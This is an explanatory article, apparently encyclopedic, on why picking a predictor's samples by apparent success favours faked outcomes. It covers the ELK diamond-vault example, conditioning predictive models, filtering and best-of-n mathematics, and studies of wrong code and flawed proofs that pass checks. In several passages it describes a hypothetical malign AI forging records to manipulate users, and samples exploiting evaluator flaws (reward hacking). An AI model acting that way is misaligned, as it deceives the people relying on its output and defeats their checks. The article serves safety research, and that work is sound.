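# Selecting a predictor's samples by apparent success, and why it favours faked outcomes

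## Predictors, records and what counts as a faked outcome

A predictive model, or predictor, is trained to estimate which observations are likely, given others. One example is a program that estimates tomorrow's likely weather readings from today's. A large language model is also commonly considered a predictor in its first stage of training, when it learns to predict how a text continues.

A predictor gives a probability distribution over possible results, so its users can sample from it repeatedly. They can ask a hundred times for a proof, a program or a research paper and keep only the attempts that look successful. This works well where success is rare but easy to recognise. But because users select for apparent success, they can also keep attempts that look successful and aren't.

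A record is the observation that reports an outcome, such as a camera image, a test log or a published paper. A faked outcome is one whose record shows a success that did not happen. This includes both fraud and honest mistakes that leave a convincing record, because anyone who relies on the record will treat them in the same way.

### The diamond in the vault

The standard illustration comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center. An imaginary building, the SmartVault, guards a diamond with sensors and actuators too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would then record. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and a second model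 learns to predict their judgements. A search procedure tries action sequences until it finds one that the second model rates highly.

Suppose the winning plan comes with footage of the diamond on its pedestal. The locks may have held, or a thief may have taken the diamond and left a replica. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which the thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera. The footage is the same in all three cases, so the rating is too, and the search doesn't favour the plan that protects the diamond.

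The predictor has made no error here, because its task was to predict what the camera would show, and the camera would show a diamond. Christiano and colleagues add that the predictor's computation must include information about the tampering, since otherwise it could not predict the footage correctly once the camera had stopped showing the room. They use the term "latent knowledge" for such information, which affects the prediction but does not appear in it.

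The obvious response is to install more cameras, which Christiano and colleagues think is sensible. They don't rely on it because it may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and nobody can tell in advance when. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, but that is a demanding standard, and a precaution that works only sometimes can still be quite useful.

### Training data as a camera

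Hubinger and colleagues argue that a language model also predicts the output of a "camera", by which they mean any process that maps the state of the world to data. A language model's camera starts with people and machines writing things. Some of the writing reaches the internet, a scraper collects part of it, filters discard part of that, and a last step splits the rest into the small units of text that the model learns to predict. The model gives its users no access to anything that cannot pass through this process.

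A published paper relates to a discovery as the footage relates to the diamond, and the predictor's target is the paper. To predict well, it needs some model of the discovery and of laboratories, journals and careers, because all of these affect which papers appear. It equally needs a model of everything that makes papers appear without discoveries.

Researchers disagree about how well the predictive account fits real systems. Hubinger and colleagues list rival accounts of what a language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics and an agent with its own goals. They find the predictive account plausible for models that have only learned to predict text, but are less sure of it for models further trained on human feedback. Much of the argument about selection holds whether or not the predictive account is right, since selection acts on a distribution of samples wherever that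 distribution came from. The account matters more for explaining why the distribution contains fakes at all, and how common they are.

### Conditioning on the record

Users steer a predictor by conditioning it. Conditioning on an event means keeping only the cases in which the event occurs and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. Prompting a language model does roughly this, because the model produces what would probably follow if the prompt had appeared in the data. Conditioning on a later event also changes the probabilities of earlier ones. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, news tomorrow of buried treasure in Toronto strongly implies that the treasure was already there yesterday. A user can therefore specify an ending, such as the announcement of a result, and have the predictor fill in a history that would lead to it.

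Let $S$ be the event that the diamond is in the vault and $R$ the event that the camera shows it there. The user wants samples from $P(\cdot \mid S)$ but cannot specify $S$, so the available samples come from $P(\cdot \mid R)$. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional, a condition on what a record shows rather than on what is true in the world. $R$ includes both real successes, where $S$ also holds, and faked outcomes, where it does not. Conditioning on $R$ removes every visible failure but keeps both kinds of outcome.

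Users can make $R$ more detailed. To get a textbook that solves the problem of aligning AI with human intentions, Hubinger and colleagues suggest also conditioning on news coverage, technical reviews, cryptographically signed testimonials from researchers, and the book being online on days other than April 1. Training data could carry tags with dates and web addresses, and users could condition on those. Each addition excludes some fakes, but each is also another observation that can be false, including an address tag.

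The blog post *Conditioning Generative Models* includes a prompt about Alice, an AI researcher who has solved 47 open problems. In the prompt, three machine proof checkers and seven well-regarded people have confirmed every solution. The post points out that the same reports could appear if Alice had taken over the world and manipulated the checkers. Its remedy is to have Alice write out some of the proofs and then to check them in the real world, rather than to add another line to the prompt.

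Christiano and colleagues named the problem of training a model to report $S$ directly "eliciting latent knowledge", and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) treats it formally. In the paper's running example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. No instrument measures sunshine. The developers can reward correct answers about rain, but for sunshine they can only reward answers that match their own best guess. A system that gives its honest estimate earns the same reward as one that gives whatever answer the developers would accept, wherever their guess is right.

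Friedl and colleagues derive two theorems from this. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern that a system can learn, every optimal system will reproduce the evaluator's verdicts instead of reporting honestly. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favour one optimal system over another may still produce one that copies the verdicts.

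The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty, but an honest system might still emerge. It also concerns methods that look only at behaviour. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, as a way forward. So the claim that nobody can condition on the fact is about present tools, though these are the tools people use for selection.

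### Where faked outcomes come from

One source of faked outcomes is tampering inside the predicted world, where something interferes with the instrument that makes the record. The thief's screen in the vault example does this, and so does Alice's control over the proof checkers. A more ordinary case would be a test log that shows no failures because somebody in the predicted project switched the tests off.

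In other fakes, the record is a piece of writing whose author set out to deceive, and no instrument is broken. Scientists sometimes publish invented data, so a predictor of scientific papers should give invented results some probability. Parody and error produce similar records without any intent to harm. Hubinger and colleagues note that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit an April Fools' post as well as a serious book, but they expect extra observations to deal with such parodies. *Conditioning Generative Models* includes an example of error, a "Confused Alice", who is an overconfident human who happened to do well on the benchmark.

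They are much more worried about authors that are AI systems, and they use chess to explain why. If a predictor is conditioned on an exceptionally strong game in 1990, the likeliest players are exceptional humans, but if the game is from 2022, a computer almost certainly played it. Similarly, the better the research a user asks for, the more likely an AI author becomes, and some possible AI authors would write to manipulate their readers. The predictor could imitate such a system even if the training data contains none, as long as it gives the system's existence some probability.

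*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) assumes that a manipulative AI could anticipate any condition a user sets and make it hold with probability close to 1. If an otherwise unlikely condition holds, that is then strong evidence that such an AI is at work. This assumption is close to the worst case. A less competent deceiver would meet fewer conditions, so a met condition would be weaker evidence for it. The size of the effect also depends on the probability the predictor assigned to such an AI before the user set a condition.

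The tampered camera and the deceitful author can both occur without any fault in the predictor. It can be accurate and have no aims of its own, because the deceit belongs to the thief or the author whose traces it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a person of ordinary ability who tries hard to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. It would be unwise to trust that person's advice, whatever their own motives. Better prediction does not remove these fakes. If one in a thousand papers of some kind is fraudulent, an accurate predictor of those papers will produce fraudulent ones at about that rate.

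The remaining source is the evaluator, which is outside the predicted world. An evaluator is whatever scores or passes a sample, such as a test suite, a language model acting as judge, a person, or a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences). A sample can get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, which researchers call reward hacking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes how this happens with reward models, which can be reasonably accurate on typical responses but much less so on unusual ones, and are known to favour certain formatting and surface patterns. When the researchers used a reward model to pick among a small language model's answers to school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at about 79% and then fell to about 72% as the number of candidates rose to 512. Some wrong answers scored well, and a larger pool contained more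 of them, even though nobody in a predicted world had deceived anyone.

The predictor's accuracy and lack of aims are less reassuring here, because developers often train a model further against the evaluator's scores. That training can make samples that exploit the evaluator's flaws more common before any selection starts.

These cases can overlap. The manipulative AI that Hubinger and colleagues describe would publish work designed to sway the people who later read the predictor's output, so its deception would take place inside the predicted world and also game a real evaluator. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A second reward model with different weaknesses may catch a formatting trick, but a second judge who sees the same footage of the same screen will be fooled too.

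### How people select samples

The base distribution is the distribution of samples before any selection. The simplest way to select from it is to draw samples until one passes a pass/fail check, and keep that one. This changes the probability of a passing sample $x$ from $p(x)$ to $p(x)/p(\text{pass})$. This is the formula for conditioning, so filtering amounts to an observation conditional that the user carries out by hand, with the evaluator's verdict as the record. If real and faked successes both pass, filtering increases their probabilities by the same factor.

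Best-of-n sampling uses a score instead of a verdict. The user draws $n$ samples independently, has the evaluator score each one, and keeps the one with the highest score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* calls this perhaps the simplest way to optimise for a score, and reports that it can compete with far more elaborate training. For WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answers questions by browsing the web, picking the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the model could visit many more websites in 64 attempts.

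A user can also add an output that passed selection to the prompt and sample again, so that the next prediction builds on it. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* considers chaining simulated research projects this way, inserting the conclusions of one into the next, to get more uninterrupted thinking time than a single prediction would allow. But if an early result was faked, all later predictions in the chain are conditioned on it.

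Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, is the usual name for what can go wrong. As OpenAI explains it, a measure stops being a reliable guide once people start aiming at it. In sample selection, the measure is the apparent score, which is what the evaluator reports about a sample. The user hopes that it tracks the true value, which is how good the sample actually is. The law is a sound warning, but it contains no quantities. It does not distinguish a filter that one sample in ten passes from one that one in a million passes, or the best of four samples from the best of sixty thousand. Anyone deciding whether to trust a selected result needs to know how much each of these procedures raises the chance that the result is fake.

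## How many of the successes that pass a check are faked

A pass/fail check is the easiest kind of selection to analyse because the user keeps the first sample that passes, whereas a graded score also ranks the samples that pass. With a pass/fail check, the share of fakes among the passing samples depends on how common real and faked successes are and how often each kind passes. For a given task, it doesn't depend on how many attempts the user makes.

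### Repeated attempts at one task

Let $s$ be the probability that a single sample passes. For the user to keep a particular passing sample $x$ on attempt $k$, the first $k-1$ attempts must all fail the check, and attempt $k$ must produce $x$. Adding up over every possible $k$ gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-s)^{k-1}\,p(x)=\frac{p(x)}{s},$$

which is the conditioning formula from the previous section. A user who succeeds on the third attempt and one who succeeds on the three-thousandth are drawing from the same distribution, as long as the task and the predictor are the same.

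Real users give up at some point. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability that a user who makes at most $N$ independent attempts ends up with a correct result:

$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right),$$

where $a$ is the probability that a single attempt is correct and also passes. The factor in brackets is the chance that anything passes at all, and it rises towards 1 as $N$ grows. The fraction $a/s$ is the share of passing samples that are correct. It doesn't contain $N$, so it is a ceiling that no number of attempts can lift.

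### The odds of a fake

Let $f$ be the share of all samples that are faked successes and $r$ the share that are real ones, and let $t_f$ and $t_r$ be the rates at which each kind passes the check. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{fake}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{real}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{f\,t_f}{r\,t_r}.$$

Suppose a user samples predicted research projects and keeps those whose record shows success. Out of 100,000 projects, 1,000 succeed. Another 100 fail but leave an identical record, perhaps because somebody in the predicted project tampered with an instrument or invented the data. Identical records pass the check equally often, so the fakes make up the same share of the successes that pass as they do of the 1,100 apparent successes, about 9%.

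Now suppose the user asks for something harder, which only 10 of the 100,000 projects achieve. If 100 others still leave a false record of having achieved it, the odds of fake to real successes become 100 to 10, so about 91% of the apparent successes are fake.

Before filtering, fakes make up one sample in a thousand in both cases. Filtering multiplies the probability of every passing sample by $1/s$, which is about 91 for the easier goal and 909 for the harder one. For the harder goal, this raises the chance of a fake from 0.1% to 91%.

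Fakes can stay this common because faking a success only requires producing the record that gets checked. Someone who switches off the tests gets a clean log no matter how hard the program was to write, and inventing a spectacular result may take little more effort than inventing a modest one. Setting a harder goal therefore reduces real successes and may leave the number of fakes almost unchanged. Fakes also make an apparent success arrive sooner than the goal's difficulty would suggest, after about 909 attempts on average for the harder goal instead of 10,000. An unexpectedly early success is a warning sign, but only to someone who has a separate estimate of how hard the goal is.

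Stopping after fewer attempts makes the user less likely to end up with a fake, but any result that passes is just as likely to be fake. With ten attempts at the harder goal, the user has about a 1% chance of getting a fake and a 0.1% chance of getting a real success, and otherwise gets nothing. With 1,000 attempts, the chances are 61% for a fake, 6% for a real success and 33% for nothing.

This affects how to read Iyengar's result that for small $N$ an imperfect check works almost as well as a perfect one. The probability of success differs by at most $N$ times the average rate at which wrong answers pass. That is reassuring if a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, as on most benchmarks, but less so for someone who will act on whatever passes.

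A better check lowers $t_f$. If it stopped 90 of the 100 fakes at the harder goal, half of the passing results would still be fakes, and it would have to stop 99 to bring that share back down to 9%. Making a check stricter doesn't change the share of fakes if it rejects the same fraction of fakes and real successes, such as half of each.

Some common checks are poor at telling real successes from faked ones. In data that Iyengar analyses, language models acting as judges passed 93% of correct answers to competition mathematics problems and 51% of wrong ones. A pass from one of these judges therefore cuts the odds that an answer is wrong by less than half.

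### A deceiver who can forge any record

Hubinger and colleagues raise a similar worry by considering who might have produced an improbable success. Their example is a full solution to the problem of aligning AI, appearing within a year. Human researchers are very unlikely to manage this. It is also unlikely that a malign superintelligence exists and publishes a false solution to manipulate people who query predictors. An accurate predictor has to compare the probabilities of these two histories, and the more the user asks for, the less likely the honest history becomes relative to the faked one.

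The comparison resembles the chess example, in which a strong enough game from 2022 was evidence of a computer player. Mathematics is moving the same way. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that on 1 August OpenAI released results from its model Astra on ten open problems, all with certificates in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A predictor conditioned on a proof like these from late 2026 should assign a high probability to an AI author.

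But nobody in the chess example is deceiving anyone, and the computer's game really is strong. The example supports the claim that high standards favour AI authors, though showing that such authors would forge results requires a separate argument.

Let $m$ be the predictor's probability that a malign superintelligence already exists, and let $g$ be the probability that the requested record would appear without one. If the superintelligence can make any record appear, the odds that it produced this one are $m$ to $(1-m)g$. Suppose $m$ is one in a thousand. The chance that the record is faked is then about 1% if $g$ is one in ten, 50% if $g$ is one in a thousand, and 99% if $g$ is one in 100,000.

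Hubinger and colleagues conclude that $m$ limits how improbable a condition can safely be. Below that limit, users should expect to get the deceiver's output. They considered conditioning on events that would hold back AI development, such as the destruction of chip factories or even a nuclear war. These events would make someone less likely to build a malign AI later, but they can't rule out one that already exists and is faking the evidence. The predictor's estimate of $m$ is the one that matters, not the user's, and uncertainty about what other AI laboratories are doing could make it quite high.

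They also consider running many predictions in parallel, each modest enough to stay above the floor. If each run independently has a chance $p$ of containing a deceiver, the user should expect to meet one within about $1/p$ runs. If instead the predictor already has enough information to tell whether such deceivers are likely, and only the user is unsure, extra runs add little risk because nearly all of them would turn out the same way.

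### When forging gets harder too

The floor depends on the near-worst-case assumption described earlier, that a deceiver can make almost any condition hold. Hubinger and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote, where they put the probability at "roughly one". The deceiver would have to care about misleading the users of predictors, guess the condition, and then bring it about. Hubinger and colleagues accept that not every malign AI would care about misleading those users.

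If the probability of all this is $\varphi$, the odds become $m\varphi$ to $(1-m)g$. According to the same footnote, the floor then falls in proportion. If $\varphi$ is one in a hundred, for example, the floor drops from one in a thousand to one in 100,000.

A fixed $\varphi$ only moves the floor, and a user who keeps setting harder goals will still reach it. The argument changes more if harder goals are also harder to fake. In the running example, real successes became 100 times rarer when the user set a harder goal. The table shows how the fakes change under different assumptions.

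| Effect of the harder goal on fakes | Real successes per 100,000 | Fakes per 100,000 | Share of fakes among passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As common as before | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| 10 times rarer | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 times rarer | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| 1,000 times rarer | 10 | 0.1 | 1% |

If a harder goal makes fakes and real successes rarer at the same rate, the share of fakes stays the same. If it makes fakes rarer faster than real successes, that share falls and the results are more trustworthy.

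Which row applies depends mostly on what the record contains. An announcement, a favourable review or a test log is only text or data, and somebody can fake one about a great achievement almost as easily as about a small one. These records belong near the top of the table. Results that are hard to produce but easy to check belong near the bottom. Hubinger and colleagues mention the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. Anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them, so nobody can fake this result without finding the factors.

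Formal proofs are nearly as good. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each problem had a budget of $300, and every solution was formally checked. In further attempts, the systems resolved two conjectures in only one of three tries. Resampling makes sense here because each new attempt adds a chance of a real proof, and the check is very unlikely to pass a false one.

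The user has to check the proof itself, because a report that checkers accepted it, like the one in the prompt about Alice, is as easy to forge as any other text. The same piece of mathematics can therefore belong at either end of the table, depending on whether the user conditions on a predicted verdict or runs a checker on the predicted proof.

Hubinger and colleagues don't think machine-checkable proofs solve the problem. People know how to formally verify almost nothing that they want from a powerful AI, and a checker may have weaknesses, especially if a person later reads the output. The first point seems more serious. The assumption that forging is nearly certain is plausible when the deceiver is a superintelligence and the condition consists of reports, but much less plausible when the deceiver is weaker or the record contains something hard to produce.

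One of their proposals is useful however high the floor is. Users can list conditions from likely to unlikely, measure how output quality changes as they work down the list, and stop when it no longer improves. Asking for more than the predictor can deliver makes a dangerous author more likely without improving the output.

### Programs that pass their tests

Fakes can be common among the successes that pass a check even without a superintelligent deceiver. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this problem in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, using short programming tasks and ordinary unit tests. The fakes in their study are incorrect programs that pass the tests, and most result from mistakes rather than deception. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the tests contained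 only whole numbers.

The tasks came from two collections, HumanEval and MBPP. Other researchers had written much more thorough tests for both, so Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the check and the extended tests as the standard for whether a program was correct. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP.

Weaker models wrote fewer correct programs, and a larger share of their passing programs were wrong. This limits how far repeated attempts can compensate for a weak model. If 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, and a strong model is right 85% of the time on its first attempt, the weak model can never catch up by resampling. Many of the weaker models were in this position relative to GPT-4o.

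The share of wrong programs also rose with the number of attempts. Extra attempts at one task don't change that share, but the tasks differ in difficulty. Models pass the easy tasks almost at once, so later passes are mostly on hard tasks, where fakes are more common.

Stroebl and colleagues give a simple model of this, with rates observed for Llama 3.1 8B. About 58% of tasks are easy, and the model solves these 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. For an easy task, the odds formula gives

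$$\frac{0.13\times 0.25}{0.87\times 1}\approx 0.04,$$

so about 4% of passing programs are wrong. For a hard task, it gives

$$\frac{0.87\times 0.25}{0.13\times 1}\approx 1.67,$$

so about 63% are wrong. The tests are equally good in both groups. The difference comes entirely from how often the model is right.

Each failure also makes it more likely that the task is hard, so a program that first passes on a later attempt is more likely to be wrong. The chance that it is wrong is about 16% for a pass at the first attempt, 42% if the first pass comes at the second, and 58% if it comes at the third. Resampling until every task had a passing program would still raise the share of tasks with correct programs to about 72%, from 56% with a single attempt each.

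Whether a pass after many attempts is worth having depends on how much harm a wrong program does. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1 and no program a value of 0, and tried different penalties for a wrong program that passes. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. Across their settings, the best number was often below 10, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. These numbers are low because of the penalty. Without it, the only drawback to another attempt would be the cost of computing.

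For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of wrong programs rose steeply with the number of attempts, but for the Code Llama and Command models it rose much more gradually, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. Tasks with poor tests account for much of the overall effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong. An average false-positive rate can therefore be misleading, because the ceiling may be close to 100% on one task and very low on another.

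Iyengar's study updates these findings by running 80,403 programs for another set of programming problems, CodeContests. The public tests let no wrong programs through on most tasks but let many through on a few, which fits the earlier pattern.

Iyengar reports that among wrong programs for HumanEval tasks, the share that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This does not contradict the finding of Stroebl and colleagues, because they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that pass.

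Some made-up accuracies show how both can hold. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. Then about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only about 5% of its passing programs are wrong. The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, perhaps because they are subtler, but it makes far fewer of them. On a task hard enough to reduce its accuracy to 10%, with the same 31% of wrong programs passing, about 74% of its passing programs would be wrong. With a fixed check, better models are therefore safer on familiar work but could be less safe on tasks near the limit of their ability.

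Work with graded scores gives some support to the finding that few attempts are enough, though for a different reason. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, examined 185 sets of scored answers in which the user keeps the highest-scoring one. In the median case, ten samples brought accuracy to within about three percentage points of its best value. They set no penalty for wrong answers, so the benefit of more samples shrank because accuracy levelled off, not because errors offset the gains.

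### Right answers with wrong reasoning

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes sound, general checks as rare exceptions, and lists comparing a numerical answer with an answer key as one of the few examples. This check is sound if the user only wants the number, but if the user wants a valid solution, it will always pass fakes that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models reach the right final answer through a flawed solution. The study used general Llama models and Qwen models specialised in mathematics, on three sets of competition problems of increasing difficulty. People read the solutions whose final answers were right and rejected those with missing steps, logical errors, wrong calculations or misunderstood concepts, but were allowed to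 ignore slips that made no difference. In one rejected solution, the model had assumed three values of an unknown function and used them to work out the answer.

Accuracy generally rose with the number of samples, whether judged by the final answer alone or by the whole solution, but the gap between the two measures persisted. More sampling produced more valid solutions without eliminating the invalid ones, as the odds formula predicts. Among solutions with right answers, the share that were flawed also rose with the difficulty of the problems, as it did with the programs.

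The link with skill is less consistent here. On problems from the AIME, a selective American contest, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower share of flawed solutions than a Llama model with 70 billion. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the Llama model more often skipping steps and making logical errors. Skill in the subject seems to matter more than model size.

Pass@N was the worst affected measure. It counts a problem as solved if any of $N$ attempts has the right answer, which amounts to using the answer key as a filter. It counted many more problems as solved than choosing one answer with a reward model did, but a larger share of the additional solutions were flawed. Researchers often treat pass@N as the upper limit of what better selection could achieve, and these results suggest that the real limit is lower.

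The study left out models trained to reason at length before answering, which have since become standard. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, tested several of these on 32 problems that a small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 tries, but never by valid reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. Better models made such flaws less common but did not eliminate them. The rates should be lower on ordinary problems, since these were chosen for being prone to flawed reasoning.

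For a small model trained only on final answers, the gap between ordinary pass@N and a version that also required valid reasoning widened as $N$ grew. With 1,024 attempts per problem on the 2024 AIME, the model reached the right answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but did so with valid reasoning on only 27%. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the reasoning and was accurate but not perfect when compared with human experts.

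Mang and colleagues also offer a partial explanation for fakes that persist on hard problems. Some solutions contained what they call miracle steps, where a failing argument suddenly reaches the right result. When they made the model answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of flaw. They suspect the model memorised answers in training, but say the evidence is only correlational. If they are right, this is a natural case of faking that doesn't get harder as the goal does, since the answer to a hard problem may be as easy to memorise as the answer to a simple one.

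Changing the base distribution can make faked successes less common. When Mang and colleagues rewarded the model for sound reasoning instead of a right answer, miracle steps fell by 71%, and the gap at 1,024 attempts narrowed from about 31 percentage points to 21.

Proofs have no answer key, so a person or a program has to judge the argument. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that its automatic grader sometimes gave high scores to polished proofs whose central claim was false. Human referees saw a similar pattern in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which tested four AI systems on ten research problems. The solutions were often careful on routine steps but vague on the hardest ones, and some cited papers that did not contain the claimed results. A hurried reader would be more likely to pass flawed proofs like these than ones with obvious errors.

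*QED* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a system that writes proofs for open problems and checks them with a language model. In one configuration, the checker accepted only 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts then accepted all 17. Such strictness does little harm when the user can keep sampling, because a wrongly rejected proof only means another attempt. But 17 proofs is a small sample. Even if 16% of all the proofs that pass this checker were wrong, a run of 17 correct ones would still happen about one time in twenty.

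## What choosing the best of n samples does to rare fakes

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ samples, always returns a sample, even if all of them are bad. It also ranks samples that a pass/fail check would treat alike, so the result depends on whether fakes score higher or lower than real successes.

### The n-times bound

However bad the evaluator is, best-of-n can't make any output more than $n$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a single draw produces the output $y$. Best-of-n can only return $y$ if at least one of the draws is $y$, so

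$$P(\text{best-of-}n \text{ returns } y)\;\le\; P(\text{at least one draw is } y)\;\le\; n\,p(y).$$

The last step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The same argument works for any set of outputs, such as all the fakes. If one sample in a million is a fake, best-of-1,000 returns a fake at most one time in a thousand, even if someone designed the evaluator to favour fakes.

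It is hard to know how common fakes are before selection. Someone who inspects 1,000 samples and finds no fakes can be 95% confident only that fewer than about three in a thousand are fake. For best-of-1,000, this puts the upper bound on the chance that the selected sample is fake above 100%, which is uninformative.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact distribution of the selected output. If no two outputs have the same score, the chance of returning $y$ is the chance that all $n$ draws score no higher than $y$, minus the chance that they all score lower. If $y$ is rare and scores higher than a fraction $u$ of the base distribution, selection multiplies its probability by about $n u^{n-1}$.

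With $n=100$, this factor is close to 100 for the very highest scores and about 37 at the 99th percentile. Selection makes outputs below roughly the 95th percentile less likely. The bound is therefore nearly exact for a rare fake with a top score, but far too high for a fake with a mediocre one.

### Selection strength in nats

Researchers usually measure the strength of selection by KL divergence instead of the largest factor. KL divergence is the average, over the selected samples, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection raised their probability. For best-of-n, this is

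$$\ln n+(n-1)\,E[\ln u]=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

because $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of $n$ samples.

The formula gives 1.4 nats for $n=10$, 3.6 for $n=100$ and 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$. Because it grows with the logarithm of $n$, strong selection soon takes a lot of compute. In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per answer to reach 10 nats.

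For filtering, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the pass rate. In the running example of predicted research projects, 1% of samples are real successes and 0.1% are faked ones, so 1.1% pass the filter and the KL divergence is about 4.5 nats.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the best-of-n formula for KL divergence, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Once best-of-n returns the higher-scoring output almost every time, more samples have little effect. The true KL divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with n.

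The formula is accurate when the $n$ draws are unlikely to repeat an output, as with long texts that all get different scores. A pass/fail check behaves more like the two-output model. In the running example, the KL divergence levels off at 4.5 nats, whereas the formula gives 10 at $n=60{,}000$.

KL divergence is a poor measure of how much a procedure favours rare fakes, because it averages over all outputs. Raising an output's probability from $p$ to 1 takes $\ln(1/p)$ nats, which is only 6.9 nats for a one-in-a-thousand fake. A procedure limited to 10 nats could always return a fake that originally had a probability of one in 22,000, though most procedures won't.

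### The same fakes with two evaluators

How much best-of-n favours the fakes in the running example depends on the evaluator. Suppose first that it only passes or fails samples. If several pass, the user picks one of them at random, and if none do, the user gets a failure. One in eleven passing samples is fake, so the chance of returning a fake is

$$\tfrac{1}{11}\left(1-0.989^n\right).$$

Now suppose the evaluator gives graded scores and every fake scores higher than every real success. This could happen if real results tend to be a little untidy, while someone inventing data can make it as clean as they like. Best-of-n then returns a fake whenever the pool contains one, which happens with probability $1-0.999^n$. It returns a real success only if the pool contains a real success and no fakes, which happens with probability $0.999^n-0.989^n$.

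| $n$ | Pass/fail: fake | Pass/fail: real | Graded: fake | Graded: real | Graded: share of fakes among successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 0.95% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 6.1% | 61% | 9.5% | 57% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 91% | 63% | 37% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 9.1% | 91% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

With the pass/fail check, fakes make up 9.1% of the returned successes for every $n$, as they did with repeated attempts. The chance of getting a fake rises with $n$ until the pool almost always contains a passing sample.

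Up to $n=10$, the two evaluators give almost the same results, because the ranking of fakes against real successes only matters when a pool contains both, and pools of ten rarely do. A pool of 1,000 contains on average about ten real successes and one fake. Under the pass/fail check, that fake is one of about eleven tied candidates, but under the graded score, a fake is selected whenever the pool contains one. Tests of the graded evaluator on small pools would therefore have shown little sign of the problem.

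The graded score is still useful for moderate $n$. The chance of a real success rises to about 72% near $n=240$ before it falls.

If the real successes had outranked the fakes, the chance of returning a fake would instead have peaked at about 3.5% near $n=95$, then fallen to 0.003% at $n=1{,}000$.

The claim that selection amplifies fakes can mean that users end up with a fake more often, or that fakes make up a larger share of the apparent successes they get. A pass/fail check raises the chance of ending up with a fake, by a factor of up to 91 in this example, but doesn't change the share. Best-of-n increases both if fakes have the top scores. If real successes have the top scores, the share falls from the start, while the chance of ending up with a fake rises for a while and then falls. That chance matters more to someone deciding whether to use the procedure, while the share matters more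 to someone who already has an apparent success and must decide whether to trust it.

### The mix at the top of the score

The winner of $n$ samples typically comes from about the top $1/n$ of the base distribution. At $n=1{,}000$, the outcome therefore depends on how the evaluator ranks a very small group of samples, and the evaluator's average accuracy can be misleading. The graded evaluator above would rank a random real success above a random sample of any other kind 99.9% of the time, so it would look excellent on a test of pairwise comparisons.

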